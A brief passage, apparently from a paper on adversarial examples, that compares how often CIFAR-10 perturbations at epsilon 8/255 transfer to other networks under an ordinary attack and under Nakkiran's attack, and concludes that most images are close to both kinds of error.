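The share of perturbations that carry over also depends on how the attacker searches. At ε = 8/255, an ordinary attack on a CIFAR-10 network almost always finds a perturbation that also fools other networks trained on the same images, while Nakkiran's attack succeeds on 98.6% of images with perturbations that hardly ever carry over. Most images must therefore be close to both kinds of error, and removing only one kind would leave the network open to attack.
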